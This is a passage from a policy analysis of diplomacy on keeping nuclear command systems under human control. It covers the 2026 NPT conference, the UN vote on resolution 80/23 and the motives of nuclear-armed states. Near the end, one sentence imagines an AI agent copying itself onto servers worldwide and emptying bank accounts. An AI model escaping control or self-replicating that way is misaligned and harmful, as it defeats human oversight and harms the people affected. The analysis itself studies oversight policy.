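Russia plausibly saw the paragraph as "unnecessary". It had just promised "decisive human involvement and judgment" in its own national report, and the other four P5 states had all made statements too. A sentence from the conference would not have required any of the five to do more about human control over the decision itself.

But in a consensus text, all five nuclear-weapon states would have made the promise to the members that had given up nuclear weapons. Russia can reinterpret or withdraw wording that it chose for itself, whereas those members would have agreed to this text too and could have cited it at every later conference. The call for transparent discussions would also have given them a reason to ask how Russia was keeping its promise.

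The wording may have been another obstacle. The paragraph avoided the term "meaningful human control", which Russia rejects, but other governments could also use "full and effective" to judge whether a state's control is good enough.

In his statement of 5 May, Belousov also argued more broadly against separate risk-reduction measures. He held that states cannot consider any disarmament initiative apart from the general political and military situation. They should first remove the causes of conflict between nuclear powers and respect one another's "core interests", he said, and no model for reducing nuclear danger could be viable without this. On this view, a promise about AI does not address the causes of the confrontation.

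He did not mention AI, so the argument explains Russia's general attitude better than its objection to this paragraph. The argument would also apply to the principle that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", since the political situation was just as bad for that principle as for human control. Yet Russia accepted a paragraph reaffirming it in the debate on Rev.2. False alarms and faulty software are dangerous even without a political dispute, and more dangerous when relations are poor.

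### Why the conference failed

Rev.4 failed mainly because of paragraph 15, not AI. The paragraph contained the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and complained that Viet had removed a passage on American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. That passage had appeared in the zero draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, and the United States had opposed it.

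Viet put the disputed paragraph in brackets and spent 22 May in consultations. That evening he announced there was no consensus and did not put the document forward for a decision. He told reporters that more than one section had caused difficulties but called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason" for the impasse. The conference was the third NPT review conference in a row to end without an agreed final document.

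None of the closing remarks summarised by the United Nations concerns human control. South Korea had endorsed the language earlier in the month, but in the closing session its delegate regretted the absence of a message to North Korea. Russia, the only state reported to have opposed the AI paragraph, regretted that Viet had not put Rev.4 forward for adoption.

If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute, the members might have adopted Rev.4, and the conference would have succeeded without any commitment to human control. The outcome on 22 May is therefore weak evidence of how much support the principle had. The deletion on 21 May is stronger evidence, because it shows what Viet thought he had to give up to get all the nuclear-weapon states to agree.

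Those concessions were selective. In the last round he removed paragraphs on North Korea's nuclear programme and the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because of Russian objections, although this upset Japan, South Korea and several European governments. But he kept language supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, despite US efforts to have that language removed. Flatoff and Kimball attribute this to the efforts of the vast majority of states that support the treaty.

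Broad support could therefore save a passage that a nuclear-weapon state disliked. The test-ban treaty had advantages that the AI paragraph lacked, including a 30-year history and a working network of monitoring stations. Human control was a new subject for a final document, and even some groups that cared most about disarmament had not made it a priority.

Its supporters also had little opportunity to restore it. According to NPT News in Review's *A Distinct Lack of Urgency as the World Burns* (2026), Viet circulated Rev.3 early on Thursday morning and asked delegations to decide whether they could accept its paragraphs rather than how to improve them. He remained available for private talks but planned no further reading of the text in plenary before the conference ended the next day.

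The failure did deprive non-nuclear states of one useful tool. Under Rev.3, each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have had to answer questions about its national report in a dedicated session at future review conferences, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. Other governments could have asked the United States which steps in "informing" a president require a human, or asked Russia what "decisive" involvement means. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately. Japan agreed, but Russia and China refused to split the package, and Viet found no consensus for the proposal.

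Supporters of human control could still reuse the unadopted wording from Rev.2. Reaching Critical Will urged delegations in 2026 to do the same with humanitarian language from the failed 2022 draft. The supporters' next opportunity in the NPT will be the preparatory meeting in 2028, three years before the next review conference.

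## Votes on the commitment outside the NPT

About seven months before Do Hung Viet removed the language on human control from the draft NPT document, Mexico proposed a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly, where no single government could have the language deleted. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although most had already endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons.

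Mexico had been consulting other governments since July 2025. On 30 October its delegate introduced the draft to the First Committee as a modest step that would add nothing to the UN budget and create no new mechanism, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted it with Mexico, and ten more states, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, co-sponsored it. All six original sponsors belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, whose members reject nuclear weapons.

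### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The operative part of the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins with a demand that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.

The Assembly's resolution goes much further than the Lima sentence, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also calls for human control over the systems that lead up to that decision and carry it out. Software that discards radar tracks before an officer sees them falls outside the Lima sentence, but under the resolution a person would have to control and oversee it. The resolution also covers older rule-based automation, so a government could not avoid the demand by arguing that its software is too simple to count as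 AI.

The resolution uses both "oversight" and "control" without defining either, so it is less clear how much control the Assembly wants. An officer who watches a system and can stop it provides oversight, but "control" might require a person to authorise each action.

The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states that have not already done so to publish national policies affirming that AI systems in NC3 will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The second promise resembles the Lima sentence but handles automatic retaliation better, since a state with such a system would struggle to argue that the system had not initiated the decision, even if leaders had switched it on beforehand.

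The policies should affirm human control and "operationalize" it by explaining how it works in practice. Governments should then tell "relevant forums" what they have done. Mexico and its partners softened this request by making the reports voluntary and adding "without prejudice to national security". They also addressed it to "nuclear-weapon States", the NPT's term for China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that it does not apply to them.

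The other two operative paragraphs call for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the affirmation China and the United States made on 16 November 2024 and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It places the affirmation in the context of military AI, a link to AI that the Lima wording lacks. It also quotes the promise of "human control and involvement" from the 2022 paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but credits only the first two states, and it cites nothing from Russia.

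Citing the Lima statement was awkward for the United States and China, because they had affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, other governments were using the statement to support a demand covering all of NC3. This gave nuclear-armed states a reason to be careful about which texts they let others build on.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates the vote to 6 November, but that was the day the committee took up a separate resolution on military AI in general.

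The full Assembly passed the text on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, North Korea and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

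The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. One was the preamble's warning that AI has "inherent technical limitations" and can produce hallucinations and misleading outputs, which could lead to accidental nuclear use. The other put the subject on the 2026 agenda. The table shows how all nine nuclear-armed states voted in the committee.

| State | Position on human control over nuclear weapons | AI's technical limits | 2026 agenda | Whole text |
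|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Affirmed | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Affirmed | No | No | No |
| France | Affirmed | No | No | No |
| Russia | Affirmed for all weapons with AI | No | No | No |
| Israel | No statement on nuclear weapons | No | No | No |
| North Korea | No clear position | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| China | Affirmed | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Affirmed in February 2026, after the vote | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
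| Pakistan | Supported in principle | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |

Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the paragraph on AI's technical limits. South Korea, which does not have nuclear weapons, voted against that paragraph but abstained on the whole text.

All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained on the resolution as a whole, making up about two-thirds of the abstentions. Japan, another American ally, also abstained, but like Belgium and Canada it voted to keep the subject on the agenda. Australia also relies on American nuclear protection but supported the resolution and both paragraphs, so an alliance with the United States did not force a government to abstain.

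Some states that had asked for a commitment to human control did not support the resolution. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Sweden abstained, and Argentina voted against it. All of them belong to the Stockholm Initiative, which had requested a joint commitment from the five nuclear-weapon states six months earlier.

### The reasons they gave

Mennesson and Harjani summarise how several nuclear-armed states explained their votes. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3.

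This describes the text accurately. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as better verification, and doesn't mention that AI might help an officer recognise a false alarm. American commanders were already telling Congress that AI would speed up human decisions in nuclear operations. By voting yes, the United States would have endorsed a list of dangers in technology it was introducing, without any mention of its reasons for introducing it.

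But adding a sentence about benefits would not have changed what the Assembly demanded. Human control is compatible with AI that works well, and McGuire, one of the officials behind the American policy, defended both. The complaint also does little to explain why the three governments voted against discussing the subject again in 2026, when they could have argued for the benefits. They may have disliked the agenda item's title, which refers only to "possible risks", or not wanted an annual debate on their nuclear systems.

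Russia argued that it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the matter because the five nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves. Starting with the five has some merit, because they know how their own systems work and could privately exchange information that they would never give to 193 governments.

Russia set no date, and the five had apparently not even agreed on a joint statement about human control. Talks among the five would also leave out four other nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan, whose leaders would have less time than most to judge a warning of attack.

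Russia preferred a different forum when the committee discussed military AI in general on 6 November. In the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate suggests holding informal talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, at no extra cost. Every UN member can take part in the Commission, so Russia was not insisting that only nuclear powers discuss military AI. The Commission and the P5 process both work by consensus, so Russia can block any result it dislikes, which it cannot do in the First Committee.

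The same delegate called it "unacceptable to exaggerate the risks and threats" of AI and argued that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation. He was speaking about a different resolution, but the argument would also explain Russia's vote against the paragraph on AI's technical limits.

Pakistan complained partly that the resolution did too little, arguing that it missed risks from AI beyond NC3. This fits Pakistan's own proposal to ban the use of AI to target another country's nuclear command systems. Pakistan also objected that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage NC3 and how much they disclose about it. The two objections are in tension, since Pakistan wanted the Assembly to cover more dangers but allow more variety in what governments reveal.

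Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, but they don't specify whether China shared the Western complaint or the Russian one. By abstaining, China did distance itself somewhat from Russia. The resolution cited a statement by Xi Jinping as a precedent, so voting against it would have been more awkward for China than for Russia.

### The subject in 2026

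The Assembly had placed the subject on its agenda for the session that opened in September 2026, so Mexico could submit another resolution there. No vote was required.

That autumn, Mexico was still promoting the idea. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reports that the foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, told reporters in Madrid on 3 November about a Mexican-led initiative to ensure that humans always take part in decisions involving weapons of mass destruction and that AI never makes them. The article does not mention a new draft or a vote, and it remains unclear whether the 2026 session produced either.

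Velasco's description differs from resolution 80/23. Like Biden and Xi, he spoke of the decision to use weapons, not of command and communications systems. He also referred to "weapons of mass destruction", which normally includes chemical and biological weapons. His version therefore covers more types of weapons than the resolution, but fewer of the steps involved in using them. If Mexico proposed a text in those terms, the United States and China would find it harder to object to the substance. But a remark to journalists after a banking conference is weak evidence that Mexico plans to do so, and Velasco may have been putting a complicated resolution into everyday language.

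### The sentence from Seoul

Some of the governments that voted no in the General Assembly had accepted similar wording a year earlier. In September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan, endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the military AI summit in Seoul. The blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons covers both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, so its wording is nearly as broad as the Assembly's demand.

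The three Western governments had an easier choice in Seoul than in the Assembly. The nuclear sentence repeated language from their own 2022 paper, countries could choose whether to join, and the sentence included no request to publish a policy on nuclear command. Other states had written the Assembly's demand, which would also apply to countries that had voted against it.

China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the blueprint. Russia rejects the whole series of summits. On 6 November 2025, its delegate said the general resolution on military AI promoted "non inclusive" formats, including these summits, and described "responsible use", the idea behind them, as an exclusively Western approach. Russia therefore had reasons to stay out of the blueprint that were unrelated to the blueprint's nuclear sentence. China's reasons are less clear, but it accepted the narrower Lima sentence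 two months after the Seoul summit.

### The appeal from the ban treaty's members

On 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the ban treaty adopted a declaration at the end of the treaty's first review conference in New York. They warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear "command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase the dangers of nuclear weapons, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

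The declaration names early warning, which resolution 80/23 does not mention separately. Some governments already define NC3 to include early warning, but naming it removes a possible excuse for leaving it out. According to the report, the members want the weapons themselves to be under human control. That resembles the "at all times" wording in the zero draft of the NPT document and raises the same problem, since missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

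All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. They had many reasons. For example, its members also called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons "imperative". A government that accepts human control as a safeguard for its arsenal would not want it to be part of a demand to give the arsenal up.

Of the 147 states at the conference, 75 were members of the treaty, 26 had signed but not ratified it, and 46 were observers. Only the 75 members made the appeal, far fewer than the 118 states that had voted for resolution 80/23. The appeal is therefore better evidence that committed opponents of nuclear weapons have persisted than that support for human control has widened.

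Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced nuclear powers even though they did not attend. She pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a broader French law on compensation for test victims. Both measures concern people harmed by past explosions. The two governments face claims from their own citizens on that subject, but no comparable group is pressing them about software in early-warning systems.

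### Whether states have "agreed"

Four governments that had promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it. A critic could conclude that their promises meant little and that nobody should describe human control as an agreed norm.

The votes do not support such a strong conclusion, because governments were voting on a package of measures. The United States can keep the promise it made in Lima and still reject a demand for human control and oversight of every part of NC3. Britain and France's 2022 promise comes closer to that demand because it covers informing and executing decisions, but they too could object to publishing policies or to an annual debate.

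No government had to vote separately on the human control paragraph. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia as the states that requested votes on the text or parts of it. Separate votes were routine, and the committee took 18 on a Japanese nuclear disarmament resolution the same day. A week later, Russia gave the numbers of eight paragraphs it would oppose in the general military AI text.

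Governments that disliked the rest of the resolution could have asked for a separate vote on the human control paragraph and supported it, but none did. They avoided voting against the principle but also passed up a chance to support it on the record. Perhaps the paragraph covered too much of NC3 for them to vote for it, and voting against it would have looked terrible.

The American vote is particularly hard to interpret. The United States opposed so many resolutions at the same session that its opposition to this one is not strong evidence of its view on human control. It alone opposed a resolution on confidence-building measures in Central Africa, and only North Korea joined it in opposing one on young people and disarmament. It also opposed the general resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare quotes its objection to "a global governance regime" for the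 technology.

France and the United Kingdom were more selective. They voted for the resolutions on Central Africa and on young people, and neither opposed nor abstained on the resolution on military AI. Their opposition to resolution 80/23 is therefore stronger evidence that they object to its particular content, and suggests that they accept Assembly discussion of military AI but not of their nuclear command systems.

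A government can accept the rule that humans must control nuclear use without also accepting either a duty to explain how it follows the rule or a particular forum's right to set the rule or ask about it.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed or supported human control in some form, and they did not withdraw those statements through their votes. Israel and North Korea have not affirmed or supported it, so the agreement is incomplete even at this level.

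Some nuclear-armed states have published policies like those the Assembly asked for without voting for the request. China abstained twice and, between the two votes, published a white paper in November 2025 that called for human control of weapons systems. The United States and Russia voted no and then included human control in their national reports to the 2026 NPT conference. These documents affirm the principle but explain little about how it works in practice, and each state chose what to disclose.

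North Korea challenged the forum's authority most bluntly. Explaining its votes on other nuclear resolutions, its delegate said that the country's right to nuclear weapons "should not be questioned" by any resolution in the committee, according to the UN Transcripts. At the same meeting, Pakistan rejected the ban treaty because states had negotiated it outside the established disarmament bodies. Russia wanted the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to talk first. All three could hold these views regardless of what they thought about the role of machines in nuclear launch.

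A rule arguably has little value if its supporters refuse to answer questions about it, especially where outsiders cannot see whether they comply, as is mostly the case in NC3. But a public promise is still useful in any forum because other governments can quote it. Mexico did this with the Lima sentence, and Washington's vote against the resolution did not remove the quotation.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that General Assembly resolutions can help show that states regard a rule as law. But it found that a series of resolutions declaring nuclear weapons illegal did not show this, partly because so many states had opposed them or abstained. By that reasoning, one resolution with 9 votes against and 44 abstentions, opposed by most of the states it concerns, would be poor evidence of a legal duty to keep NC3 under human control.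 The resolution would not count against a political norm that those states have declared separately.

The United States and China, whose sentences match, have therefore "agreed" only in an informal sense. It would be misleading to say that the nuclear-armed states as a group have agreed, because they have made overlapping promises but have not accepted a common text or a duty to account for their actions.

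States can still change their positions after a vote. India abstained on the General Assembly resolution in December 2025, then promised human control at the Conference on Disarmament twelve weeks later. The resolution had urged states to make such declarations, but the timing alone does not show that it influenced India.

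## Why nuclear-armed states accepted the narrow commitment

Seven nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control, although they agree on little else about nuclear weapons. The simplest explanation is that the promise took away almost nothing they wanted to keep, which rests on six premises:

1. The promise matched existing policy, so it cost little.
2. Leaders want to keep the authority to launch for themselves.
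3. Each country is safer if its rivals keep the promise.
4. The promise concerns one decision in a few countries.
5. It requires no inspection and no disclosure.
6. It leaves governments free to use AI elsewhere in NC3.

### What the promise cost

The United States, Britain and France had all promised human control by the end of 2022, so the Lima sentence committed the United States to nothing new. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that it changed nothing for China either, and that the two governments negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy". They cite no record of the talks, but nobody has reported that either country changed its nuclear forces as a result.

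How much China gave up is harder to judge, because automation may be becoming more useful to it. Su and colleagues report American claims that China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. They also quote Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, who said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes". A machine that decides quickly is of little use to a country that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate later, but it might be more useful to one that plans to fire within minutes. China may therefore have given up the option of automation just as its value was increasing, although a person can still give the order under launch on warning.

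Low cost cannot be the whole explanation, since governments decline to make plenty of cheap promises.

### The leader's own authority

Chinese experts give a more positive reason. Jiang (2026), of Fudan University, writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the Lima understanding is meant to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions and so to secure the national leadership's "absolute control". Jiang treats a machine that launches missiles much like a general who disobeys orders. Any leader could support a rule against both. China's white paper expresses the same concern about unauthorised actions, and Russia's national report reserves the decision for the president.

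North Korea shows that a leader's wish to keep authority is not enough to secure the commitment. Kim Jong Un was not among the first to make it, and his country has a law that provides for an automatic nuclear strike. A leader who fears being killed at the start of a war has a reason to arrange retaliation that does not depend on him. Russia's Perimetr serves the same purpose. The wish for personal control is therefore weakest among leaders with this fear, who are also the most tempted to automate.

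### Whether restraint depends on the rival

The American commission that proposed the declaration in 2021 used the prisoner's dilemma to argue for it. If that model was right, an unverifiable promise should have been worthless, because each side would gain by breaking it. Two other models from game theory fit the same choice.

| Model | Best choice if the rival keeps humans in control | Best choice if the rival automates | Use of an unverified promise |
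|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Automate | Automate | None, since both sides want to break it |
| Assurance game | Keep humans in control | Automate | Large, if the rival believes it |
| No conflict of interest | Keep humans in control | Keep humans in control | Small, since both would comply anyway |

The three Western powers made their promises without waiting for Russia or China, which fits the last model best. They seem to have been unwilling to trust machines with this decision, whatever their rivals did. MacCarthy and Schonander also hold that neither China's restraint nor America's depended on the other's.

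A rival's compliance still matters a great deal, because a false alarm in an automated Chinese system could trigger a launch that destroys American cities. But this better explains why the United States asked for the commitment than why China made it.

The rest of NC3 looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. The European Leadership Network (2025), a research group, writes that all five nuclear-weapon states are considering AI for their nuclear operations, including functions that could affect decisions on nuclear use. It gives fear of falling behind adversaries as one reason. A government with that fear would want faster warning and planning software whatever its rivals promised. This may be why the wording that China and the United States share covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

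### Few parties, no inspectors and free use of AI

The five had apparently not agreed on a joint text by 2026, even though the group was small. Its size did keep out governments with a different objection. In February 2023, the United States included a sentence on human control over nuclear use in a draft declaration on military AI, which it hoped many countries would join. By November it had removed the sentence. Lawfare quotes the State Department's Bonnie Jenkins, who explained that many governments had welcomed the sentence but that Washington did not want it to become "a stumbling block".

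Su and colleagues attribute the removal to doubts among officials from countries without nuclear weapons. In closed meetings, some worried that a rule about human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Nuclear-armed states do not share this worry, because their deterrence policies already assume that a leader may decide to use nuclear weapons.

The lack of inspection probably mattered more than the number of parties. Before the 2023 summit, Breaking Defense reported no sign that either China or the United States would accept a binding limit on AI, and noted that American law arguably required Congress to approve one. The commitment was only a sentence in two readouts, so it was not legally binding and did not need congressional approval.

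Chinese scholars who want to go further do not expect inspections soon. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, considers mutual transparency about nuclear weapons difficult to achieve in the near term. Jiang makes eight recommendations but concedes that together they "fall far short" of credible and verifiable assurances. The nuclear-armed states' refusal to vote for resolution 80/23, which asked them to publish policies, also fits this premise. But the resolution also covered all of NC3, so their refusal cannot be attributed to disclosure alone.

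There is direct evidence that both sides wanted to keep using AI elsewhere in NC3. Sun, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the Lima understanding "a clear red line" but says a complete ban on AI in NC3 is "unrealistic", and wants both countries to consider AI's benefits. Jiang says Chinese strategists think AI could speed up NC3, improve awareness of a crisis and make the system more resilient, but could also overload leaders with information. American commanders claim similar benefits.

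This premise explains the Lima statement better than it explains the Western promise of 2022, which also covers the work of informing a leader's decision. But the three governments promised only that people would take part in that work, which still allows them to use AI for it.

### Why China waited until November 2024

If the promise required so little, China could have made it years earlier, and it had already come close. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, published two months before Lima, experts said China had signalled to the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control but had avoided direct official statements about AI and nuclear decisions.

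After the 2023 summit, Lawfare suggested several reasons for this caution. The two governments had rarely discussed military AI and did not trust each other. The United States had already made the promise on its own, so it had nothing new to offer in return. Chinese officials may also have shown "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Zhao (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that Chinese officials wanted to stabilise the political relationship before taking on nuclear issues.

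All these reasons concern the drawbacks of making a nuclear deal with Washington, not of keeping humans in charge, so they are compatible with the view that the policy itself required China to give up little.

These reasons do not explain the timing. Trust had hardly recovered by November 2024, since China had suspended arms control talks that July. But the wording was now narrower than the American policy of 2022, and Xi could affirm it at a summit without reopening those talks. Biden was also about to leave office, so his officials had little time to ask for more. China has not said whether any of this influenced its decision.

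If reactive devaluation shaped China's position, China would prefer wording that does not come from Washington, and it did publish its own formula in the white paper a year later. But it also abstained on resolution 80/23, which came from Mexico, so dislike of American proposals can explain only part of its behaviour.

### Whether states resist the rule or what comes with it

A defender of the nuclear-armed states could reply that they object to definitions, reporting and the forum, not to human control. The best evidence is France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which it delivered for itself, Britain and the United States. The French delegate explained why the three had not supported Mexico's resolution and then, in the same paragraph, reiterated their "long-standing commitment to maintain human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions.

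The United States also had a low opinion of such texts in general. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), it told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was the failure of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control, "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements."

Russia objected to the definitions and the forum. According to the UN's automatic transcript, its delegate said that states had no shared understanding of AI or human control, so any declaration would be "speculative". But Russia made its own promise in 2026 without defining the terms.

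Egypt's account counts against the defence. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), also an automatic transcript, its delegate regretted that Mexico had given up a considerable part of the draft's ambition, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back". If those states had objected mainly to the wording, the concessions might have won over at least one of them. A government that secretly wanted to keep the option of automation would also have a reason to complain about definitions.

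The clearest test would be a vote on the Lima sentence alone, without a request for reports or any mention of the rest of NC3. No government is known to have proposed such a vote. If Russia or China voted against the sentence, the defence would fail for that country. A vote in favour would show only that the country accepts the rule in public.

Even that test would not remove the objection to the forum. In 2026 China and the United States both declined to join the declaration of a military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China still sent a delegation, whose leader explained China's idea of "human-centered" military AI there.

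### The link to no-first-use

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated in October 2025 that this policy "will not change". Jiang reports that some Chinese experts believe no-first-use would greatly simplify NC3 and ease the time pressure on leaders, and so address the underlying cause of the danger of AI and nuclear conflict.

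The argument is that if both sides believed each other's no-first-use promises, a sudden warning of attack would be more likely to be a false alarm. Leaders could then wait for better evidence and would have less need for software that helps them decide within minutes.

But outsiders cannot verify a promise of no first use or a promise of human control, and a government that doubts a rival's no-first-use promise will keep its fast warning systems. A no-first-use policy also does not strictly require a country to wait for an attack to land. Yang said that China could retaliate before the enemy's weapons landed, and a government could call this second use because the enemy had already fired. The time pressure eases only if leaders are willing to absorb an attack first, which requires forces that would survive it. Jiang similarly says that deterrence will keep working as long as a country can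 reliably strike back.

Some American advocates of arms control argue along the same lines. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wants governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. But for Beijing the argument has a diplomatic advantage, because China already has a no-first-use policy and the United States does not, so linking the two subjects puts most of the burden on Washington.

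China did not insist on this link in Lima, where it affirmed human control without any American promise on first use. Jiang does not treat no-first-use as a precondition either. His first recommendation is a renewed promise of human control, and he lists no-first-use among the subjects for later dialogue. The link is therefore better evidence of what China may ask for in return for a wider commitment than of why it accepted the narrow one. Russia makes a comparable demand by refusing to discuss AI in nuclear forces separately from strategic stability as a whole.

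### Rival explanations

Three other motives could have produced the same promises.

| Motive | What governments would then do | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fear of accidental war | Check their own systems and hold technical talks, even in secret | The United States reviewed its nuclear safeguards in 2022 | No sustained talks on carrying out the promise |
| A summit's need for a result | Announce something simple at a summit, with little follow-up | Lima fits closely | Most of the promises came outside summits |
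| Reputation as a responsible power | Speak to a wide audience and avoid opposing the principle in public | The United States and Russia put the promise in their NPT reports | The United States, Britain and France had made the promise but voted against resolution 80/23 |

American officials linked the promise to reputation. In May 2024 the State Department's Paul Dean called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. After Lima, Sullivan cited the sentence as proof that the two rivals could work together "on a responsible basis" (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). His remark could equally reflect the need for a summit result. Sun thinks this kind of motive could work again, because President Trump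 wants an image as a "peace president".

An offer of confidential technical talks would help separate these motives. A government that feared accidental war would have reason to accept, since it could learn how its rival prevents false alarms, while one that cared mainly about its image would gain little from talks nobody knew about. If military records showed that China issued new rules for its missile force after Lima, the sentence would look like more than a summit announcement. China's negotiating records might also show whether officials discussed accidents or only the wording and the date.

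On present evidence, the best explanation for why governments were willing to make the promise is that it required little of them and their leaders wanted to keep their authority. The summit best explains why China made it when it did. Fear of accidents may have motivated the American request, but Sullivan himself saw no imminent danger, and neither side has acted with much urgency since.

### What happened after the 1985 declaration

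US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev set a precedent for a brief summit statement on nuclear weapons in Geneva in November 1985, when they agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had been saying this since 1982. As in Lima, both governments adopted a position that one of them already held, and neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

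The sentence did not stop the arms race by itself, and the world's stockpile peaked the following year at about 70,000 warheads. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors checked that they complied. The sentence may have helped improve relations, but the negotiations that led to the treaty had begun before the sentence was issued.

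On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said they intended to strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use, which have a similar purpose to human control. The declaration did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine seven weeks later or from making nuclear threats. Within days of the invasion, President Putin publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher state of readiness.

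The declaration let other governments hold Russia to words its own president had endorsed, and in 2026 Russia used it to accuse the Western powers of risking a nuclear clash. Both sides still treated the declaration as a standard, even though each thought the other was ignoring it.

The human control commitment would be harder to use in this way because a government could automate part of its launch system without outsiders noticing, whereas nuclear threats are public. Lima also lacked the negotiations that accompanied the Geneva sentence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the US–Chinese AI talks of May 2024 did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. It attributes this mainly to staffing, because diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without institutions that had both the technical knowledge and the authority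 to continue them.

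## Why wider AI control risks have no place in nuclear forums

Unlike the Geneva talks of 2024, nuclear forums have not dealt with advanced AI in general. The proposals that reached the 2026 NPT conference, like resolution 80/23, deal with AI only where it touches nuclear weapons or the treaty's own work. None covers what governments should do if people lose control of an AI system elsewhere. Five obstacles could explain this: the NPT's subject, the role of private companies, the consensus rule, the lack of an agreed definition, and the refusal of major powers to accept UN authority over AI.

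### A treaty about nuclear weapons and energy

The NPT's articles cover the spread of nuclear weapons, inspections, peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament, and its review conferences examine how well members are carrying them out. A company's loss of control over its software would not fit easily under any of these articles. Even the Stockholm Initiative conceded a similar weakness in its own AI proposals.

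In practice, members interpret the treaty's scope broadly. The 2026 drafts covered the Zaporizhzhia power plant and interference in command and control, neither of which the treaty mentions. Russia reportedly called the paragraph on AI "unnecessary", which is different from saying it fell outside the treaty. Members seem to accept topics with some link to nuclear weapons, materials or facilities. An AI agent that broke into a reactor's control system would probably qualify, but one that copied itself onto servers around the world and emptied bank accounts would not, however much damage it did.

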